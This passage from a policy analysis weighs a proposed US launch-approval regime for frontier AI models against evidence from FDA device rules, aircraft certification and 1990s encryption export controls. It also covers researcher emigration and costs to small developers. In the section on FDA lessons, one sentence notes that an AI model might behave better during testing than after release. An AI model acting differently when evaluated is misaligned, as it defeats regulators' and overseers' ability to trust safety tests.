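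Researchers were much more likely to feel unsafe than to leave. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving. Only 13% of the AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied, who worked in the country during the same years, left. The two groups differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat a survey about leaving as a forecast.

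The Initiative resembles the June directive more than a launch licence. Both treated people's foreign ties as a problem, although the directive accused no one of a crime and lasted less than three weeks. A 30-day wait for a product casts no suspicion on the person who built it. If officials repeatedly imposed nationality bans, the experience of these scientists suggests that some people would leave, but gradually, so little of the effect would be visible by December 2026.

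### China's limits on foreign travel

A researcher who returns to China may need government approval to travel abroad. Chinese agencies have begun to require it for people in advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* reports that officials choose people, including founders and researchers, by their strategic value rather than by rank or employer.

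This makes China a worse refuge from American rules, especially for the most accomplished people. A minor engineer might come and go freely, but someone who had led work on a frontier model in California would be an obvious candidate for the list. By moving, she would avoid a month's wait to release a model but risk officials stopping her from attending a conference or visiting her children at an American university.

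China has been tightening these restrictions. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Investment rules that took effect in July 2026 also restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Other rules allow the authorities to impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break export controls.

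The travel limits also keep some researchers from taking jobs in the United States, so American companies may find it harder to replace anyone they lose. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that the share of the university's engineering graduates who apply for American doctorates has already fallen from about half before the pandemic to about a fifth.

Europe is another possible destination besides China. Industry observers quoted by The State of AI thought tough controls could send people there or to other places with lighter rules. Europe has no launch licence, and researchers there can travel freely. But most of the frontier laboratories are in the United States, so someone who moved to Europe to avoid a month's delay might have to give up working on the most capable models. A researcher whom the government had barred from those models would have much less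 to lose by moving.

### Researchers who want a slower pace

Many researchers have asked the government to do more. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement on slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

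Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatures by 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Half of these signatures came from Anthropic, less than a month after the government lifted its controls on the company's models. If the directive had turned Anthropic's researchers against government involvement in general, fewer of them would probably have signed. On the weekend of the directive, Dean Ball speculated that some safety-minded employees at Anthropic might welcome it because it could slow AI down.

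The letter cannot show what most researchers think. Only 4% of staff at these companies signed, although Mowshowitz thought the proportion was much higher among well-known researchers. Some who agreed may have kept quiet for fear of annoying their employers. The LinkedIn totals also include salespeople, lawyers and other non-researchers. The signers did not ask for a launch licence, and someone could want an international agreement on automated research but still object to a federal official deciding when a coding model goes on sale.

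Some researchers have resigned because they thought their employers were moving too fast. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in August, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* reports that Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both former employers of "gambling with our lives". It describes a "growing exodus" of safety-focused scientists but names only these two.

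The State of AI reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His point supports a rule that binds every company, which might have made it easier for Anthropic to keep him. But he was mainly worried about AI systems that improve themselves, and a veto that covered only launches might not have changed his mind. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company.

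Anthropic's experience suggests that caution can help a company hire. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's earlier conflicts with the White House, including its refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons, had strengthened its reputation for safety among the engineers it wanted to recruit. Semafor gave no hiring figures. Recruits who admired Anthropic for resisting the government might not welcome a law that gave the same government a veto over its products. They might also care more about whether an employer keeps its principles than about who approves its products.

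Public resignations are a poor sample of researchers' reasons for leaving or declining jobs. A researcher who quits because she thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to say so publicly, but one who turns down a job because she is tired of waiting for officials has little reason to mention it, and the company may not want to publicize losing her. Resignations over safety are therefore easier to find than cases that would support the industry's warning, even if those cases are more common.

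### Data that could test the claim

The companies already have much of the evidence needed to answer this. Anthropic could compare the share of candidates who accepted its job offers before and after 12 June 2026, and separate those who needed a visa from citizens and permanent residents. The directive barred only those who needed a visa from the models. If acceptances fell among visa holders but held steady among the others, the nationality ban would be the likely cause. If they fell equally in both groups, candidates may have worried about delays, the company's future, or something unrelated. The same figures from Google and Meta would help, since new visa fees would have affected their foreign candidates too.

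OpenAI's records would be more useful for judging the effect of an ordinary launch delay. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 affected both American and foreign researchers, and the government did not bar OpenAI's foreign staff from the model. The warning would be supported if resignations rose among the people who had built the model, especially if they mentioned the delay in their exit interviews.

The numbers might be too small to show whether permission drives researchers away. If a company made 200 offers in each period and acceptances fell from 80% to 75%, it would have lost ten recruits, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Pooling several companies' records would help, as would an experiment in which researchers chose between hypothetical job offers that differed in pay, computing power, and how long the government could hold a finished model. Their choices would at least show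 how much extra salary they would want in exchange for accepting a month's delay.

Any such study should also record where researchers go when they leave. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI is a loss to Anthropic but not to the United States, and one who leaves a frontier lab for an American university may train people the labs later hire.

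## What approval rules did in medicine, aviation and encryption

The American government has held up the launches of only two AI companies, so people trying to predict the effects of a permanent system look to industries that have had approval rules for decades. Opponents of approval cite slow aircraft reviews and the encryption controls of the 1990s, while supporters cite safe medicines and safe flying. Researchers have measured the effects best in medical devices, because the FDA reviews some devices much more strictly than others and has sometimes moved a device from one level of review to another.

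### The first device of a new kind

Companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a high-risk medical device. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies that invented a new kind of device waited 34% longer for approval than competitors that followed with something similar. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. The approvals dated from 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier version with the same title, Stern (2014).

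The extra wait therefore reduced the pioneer's reward for being first. It equaled 16% to 21% of the time the pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern estimated that a delay this long cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Stern found that a device's technological novelty had little to do with how long it waited for approval. The bigger problem seems to have been that examiners did not know what evidence to ask for and companies did not know what to send. After the FDA published formal guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

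If a 30-day AI review took 34% longer for the first model with a new ability, it would take 40 days, and the next developer would gain ten days on the leader. The delays of June 2026 loosely fit this pattern. Anthropic, the first to have a model that good at hacking, lost 19 days and OpenAI lost 13, although the government used different methods in the two cases. The Cato Institute complained in July that nobody knew what would make these models safe enough to release, which is the kind of uncertainty Stern blamed for delays.

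A fixed deadline would remove the pioneer's disadvantage, but examiners might run out of time on the model they understood least. Guidance published before the pioneer applied would help more. Officials can write a hacking test in advance because they know what hacking involves, but they cannot write a test for an ability that nobody expected.

In an online discussion of the research, Stern (2013) explained that approval extends the first drug company's time alone on the market but shortens the first device company's. Drugs are a fairly uniform category that officials have regulated for decades, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Language models are also fairly uniform, in that every developer's model can take the same tests. An experienced AI regulator might therefore disadvantage pioneers less than a new one would.

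### Devices moved to lighter review

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured how much approval discourages invention by following devices whose rules had changed, since waiting times do not show this. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. For Class III, the riskiest, a company generally needs clinical evidence and approval, which cost $75 million on average. For Class II, it usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. For Class I, it generally only has to register its factory. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

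Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and 56 it had moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers compared them with devices that had similar earlier records, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. If innovation rose among the reclassified devices but not among the comparison devices, lighter review was the likely reason.

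| After the change | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up 140% to 337% | Up 62%, but not clearly so in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600%, counting device submissions | Up 72%, counting patents |
| Prices of related procedures | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

The 600% increase started from a low base, with a typical device type going from one new company every ten years to about seven. Still, strict review had evidently kept many products off the market. The patents companies filed after the move to Class II also received more citations and were worth more.

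More surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA lifted the Class II requirements. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. Meeting the requirements had given companies a defence in court. Once deregulation removed that defence, large companies, which had the most to lose, put more effort into safety. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not improve.

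This is evidence against Dean Ball's suggestion to give certified AI companies legal protection. However, Rogers found smaller safety gains among small firms, which have less money to lose in court.

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubted the safety results in an earlier draft of Rogers's paper. He pointed out that the FDA's injury database gradually expanded between 1991 and 1996 to include reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers. Many devices moved to Class I during the same period, so changes in reporting could look like changes in safety. In the 2025 version, Rogers also measured injuries per medical procedure for 15 of the device types and got similar results. Fiedler accepted that reclassification could greatly increase innovation, but thought the Class III results would not apply to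 most devices in that class because the FDA had chosen unusual ones to move.

Rogers's findings apply even less to the first AI model with a dangerous ability, because Rogers studied established products. Rogers estimated that moving products from Class III to Class II reduced safety for those on the market for less than about 30 years and improved it for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was 63 years. No AI model is close to either age. However, years are a poor measure for a product that millions of people can use within weeks of its launch, because ordinary faults will appear much sooner, though a rare catastrophic one might not.

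For AI, these results suggest strict review for the first model with a dangerous ability and lighter review for later models with the same ability. Most launches would avoid strict review, but the disadvantage that Stern found for pioneers would grow, because a leading developer would go through the full review and its competitors would benefit from what the reviewers learned.

Strict review can also do more good than harm. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American medical device rules with the European Union's, which required less testing. They estimated that the American rules roughly maximised the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, and that Europe would gain from more testing. Buyers learned from the tests which devices worked, and this benefit made up for later launches.

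### What approval needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, does not think its methods would transfer easily to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. They think the two powers work best together, because a company that cannot sell a drug without good test results has a strong reason to do the tests properly. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which rich technology companies can treat as an ordinary business expense.

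A drug company also wants to stay on good terms with the FDA because it will need approval for its next drug. An AI developer that launched a model every few months would need its regulator's goodwill more often. This dependence would make it easier for a regulator to enforce safety rules, but also to extract favours.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because officials can identify the product and its maker. They know most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. They can also tell whether a company has run its tests. A company would struggle to sell many unapproved drugs in secret, partly because insurers would not pay for them.

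Frontier AI meets these conditions less well. A drug is the same molecule after approval, but a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may make it more dangerous than the version the regulator examined. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors tested how America's two big mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, would cope with a downturn, but did not try a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

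Carpenter and Ezell thought the hardest problems were enforcing the rules and finding reliable warning signs of a catastrophe. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish follow-up studies after a drug is approved. Companies promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

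The paper leaves open the possibility that approval could work. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Testers have also made progress since 2024, especially in cybersecurity, where they can check whether a model breaks into a target. Approval would therefore be easier to apply to hacking than to loss of human control, for which there is still no agreed test.

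The FDA acquired its powers slowly. Under a 1906 law, officials could remove a bad drug from sale but could not stop a company from launching one. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required review before sale. In 1962, it also required proof that drugs worked. This history supports OpenAI's proposal to let CAISI build up expertise before anyone considers giving it a veto. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if one of them could be irreversible.

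They also describe drug approval as an exception to the idea that countries compete by loosening their rules. European governments long approved drugs more easily than the FDA did, but Europe later moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider Europe stricter. AI may not follow this example, because a European drug company has to satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans, whereas a Chinese developer can publish a model's parameters online for Americans to download.

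### How long aircraft reviews take

Daniel Castro's figure of five to nine years for aircraft reviews is correct for a new type of aircraft, according to the FAA's website. The FAA gives a range of three to five years for an amended type certificate, which a manufacturer needs when it changes a design the agency has already certified. The amended certificate covers both the change and its effect on the original design, according to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*.

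A model trained from scratch is more like a new type of aircraft, while an update to a model already on sale is more like a modification to an existing one. Most AI launches that look like new products to customers probably fall somewhere in between. Either kind of review would last much longer than a frontier model stays competitive, so the distinction matters less than it seems.

The time between application and approval can overstate how long a developer waits with a finished product. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX, a modified version of an earlier aircraft, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, but the MAX first flew in January 2016. For the first four years, the FAA was reviewing an aircraft that Boeing was still designing and building. Only the last 14 months resembled a wait for a finished product, and even then Boeing was carrying out test flights that it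 would have needed anyway.

Castro's comparison therefore greatly exaggerates how long an aviation-style review would delay a release. An AI developer could likewise involve officials early, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

A 30-day wait would still not look trivial if delays were fairly compared as a share of a product generation. Airlines began flying the previous generation of the 737 about 20 years before the MAX, so 14 months was about 6% of a generation. For an AI model that leads the market for four months, 6% would be about a week, much less than 30 days.

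The Boeing 737 MAX also shows that a long review can miss a dangerous flaw. During certification, FAA experts tested the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software in flight. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than a few extra months of testing would have.

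In April 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page described the MAX as having "minor changes" from the earlier design, but by July 2025 the same passage read "major changes". A regulator that thinks a change is minor is likely to examine it less closely, so an AI developer would have a reason to describe a powerful new model as an update. Officials could avoid this by deciding what to test based on a model's capabilities rather than its version number.

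Modifications can also take longer than expected to certify because something is wrong with them. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that Boeing struggled to certify two later versions of the MAX, both of which had problems with their engine de-icing systems. Some of that delay came from the regulator checking that the aircraft were safe, as it is supposed to do.

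The FAA has more than 1,300 certification staff but still relies on manufacturers' employees to do some of its checks. It says American aviation would probably have been stifled without this arrangement. In 2022 it required manufacturers to investigate any attempt to interfere with these employees' work. An AI regulator modeled on aviation regulation, as Dario Amodei proposes, would probably also depend on the companies' own experts, and would need similar protection for them.

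### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government treated encryption software as a munition and limited the length of the keys in products that companies could export. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Companies could sell strong encryption at home, but many sold a weaker version abroad or stayed out of foreign markets, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). The export limits were closer to the June directive against Anthropic than to a launch licence, because they depended on who the customer was.

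The industry's predictions were much like today's. Stephen Walker, who ran a computer security company and was testifying partly on its behalf, told a House subcommittee that the controls penalised American software companies without keeping good encryption from foreigners (Walker, 1993). The computer industry association CCIA warned that the controls would encourage foreign competitors and move jobs abroad. By the mid-1990s, experts projected losses of billions of dollars.

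A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found in 1996 that American companies still dominated the world software market. It did not put a dollar value on lost sales, according to The Washington Post's *Encryption rules hurt exporters* (1996). Rebecca Gould of the Business Software Alliance argued against waiting for such evidence, saying that once the industry could show it had lost market share, it would already be "losing the whole ballgame". AI companies make the same argument about customers who adopt Chinese models. It is hard to test because even if no losses have appeared, they could still come later.

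The number of foreign encryption products did grow, from 656 made in 29 countries in 1997 to 805 made in 35 countries about a year and a half later, according to *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and foreign products were on average as good as American ones. But the survey didn't measure sales, and the growth of the internet would have led to more foreign products even without the controls. The 1997 survey had also found 963 American products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, partly funded the 1999 research.

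The best example of a lost market was Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, because Brokat used it to win customers and then sold them other software. This supports Brad Smith's argument that a short absence can do lasting damage. However, Brokat became insolvent in 2001, while the American technology industry came to dominate much of the internet.

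Foreign companies also benefited from suspicion of American products. The government study found that customers could not judge how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label. Some foreign companies advertised that American products came with red tape and weak security. Z.ai and Sakana made a similar pitch in June 2026, when they offered models that the American government could not switch off.

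President Bill Clinton relaxed the controls in stages. In 1996 he moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. For a time, companies could export stronger products if they agreed to keep copies of the keys that investigators could obtain. Industry and privacy groups fought this condition, and the government dropped it. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would end nearly all restrictions on retail encryption products.

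The main argument against export controls on encryption was that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. A 1999 U.S. Senate bill would have allowed exports whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. A similar rule for AI would let officials delay a model only while no foreign developer offered its most dangerous abilities. Chinese models are about four to seven months behind in hacking, so a 30-day review would usually pass this test, but a year-long one would not.

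Castro cites encryption to support his claim that approval would not stop determined criminals, but frontier AI is harder to copy than encryption was. The mathematics of encryption was public, and a small team of good programmers could turn it into a product. A frontier model requires scarce chips and a lot of money, so foreign developers take longer to catch up.

The controls also created a security risk that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old, weak encryption designed for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. A rule that made developers maintain a weaker AI model for foreigners might have similar side effects, but delaying the same model for everyone would not.

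### Fixed costs and small developers

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks that large AI companies would gain from rules that hurt everyone else. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan of 30 November "regulatory capture". He wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when those labs sell a single family of models. He thinks the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

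A hypothetical example shows why a developer's size matters. Suppose a large developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and a small one has $100 million. Each must spend $24 million a year on compliance, a figure taken from the cost of a Class II medical device. Each also waits 30 days to launch a model and loses only 2% of its annual revenue, because most customers keep using its older models in the meantime.

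| Illustration | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Compliance | $24 million (0.12% of revenue) | $24 million (24%) |
| Lost sales from the delay | $400 million (2%) | $2 million (2%) |
| Total | $424 million (2.1%) | $26 million (26%) |

Large developers would care mostly about the wait for approval, so a shorter review would help Anthropic or OpenAI a lot. It would do almost nothing for a start-up, which would care mostly about compliance and needs cheaper tests. Cutting the regulator's fees might not help much either, since Carpenter and Ezell note that the main expense of approval is usually the testing beforehand rather than the agency's decision.

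The medical evidence supports Sacks on this point. Rogers found that when devices moved from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Stern found that financially constrained companies were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among the companies that followed them. Experience could matter in AI too, because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with government testers since 2024 and a newcomer would have to learn the process.

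But high costs for small firms do not prove regulatory capture, because a government can write an expensive rule for good reasons without any company's help. The charge is more plausible when a leading company drafts the rule, as Anthropic did with its bill in October, and keeps a requirement that burdens competitors without making anyone safer. Amodei's proposals would also burden Anthropic heavily, particularly by making it wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its own research.

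The usual reply to Sacks is that small developers would be exempt. Amodei's rules would apply only above a set amount of computing power, and Demis Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups whose models are below the frontier. In the example, the small developer's compliance bill would fall from $24 million to zero, and it would not have to wait. It might gain customers while the large developer's model was under review.

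A threshold must also account for custom models, which are the strongest part of Sacks's argument. A software company that adapted 50 models for its clients and had to spend $24 million on each would pay $1.2 billion. If the law counted only the computing power used to adapt a model, nearly all of these models would be exempt. Lawmakers would have to specify whether to count only that computing power. Otherwise, every customised version would again raise Carpenter and Ezell's problem of deciding what counts as a new product.

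Approval might even help some small companies. A bank may hesitate to buy from an unknown start-up, and a certificate from a respected examiner could reassure it. Grennan and Town found that buyers learn from testing, which suggests that this benefit can be substantial. A start-up could volunteer for the test when the certificate was worth more than the cost, and otherwise rely on the exemption.

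However, the exemption could miss some dangerous models. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A start-up could take a powerful open-weight model and make it much better at hacking while spending very little on computing power. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover this case, but the start-up would have to test its model to find out whether it was exempt. To spare small firms that cost, the government would have to provide a cheap first test itself.
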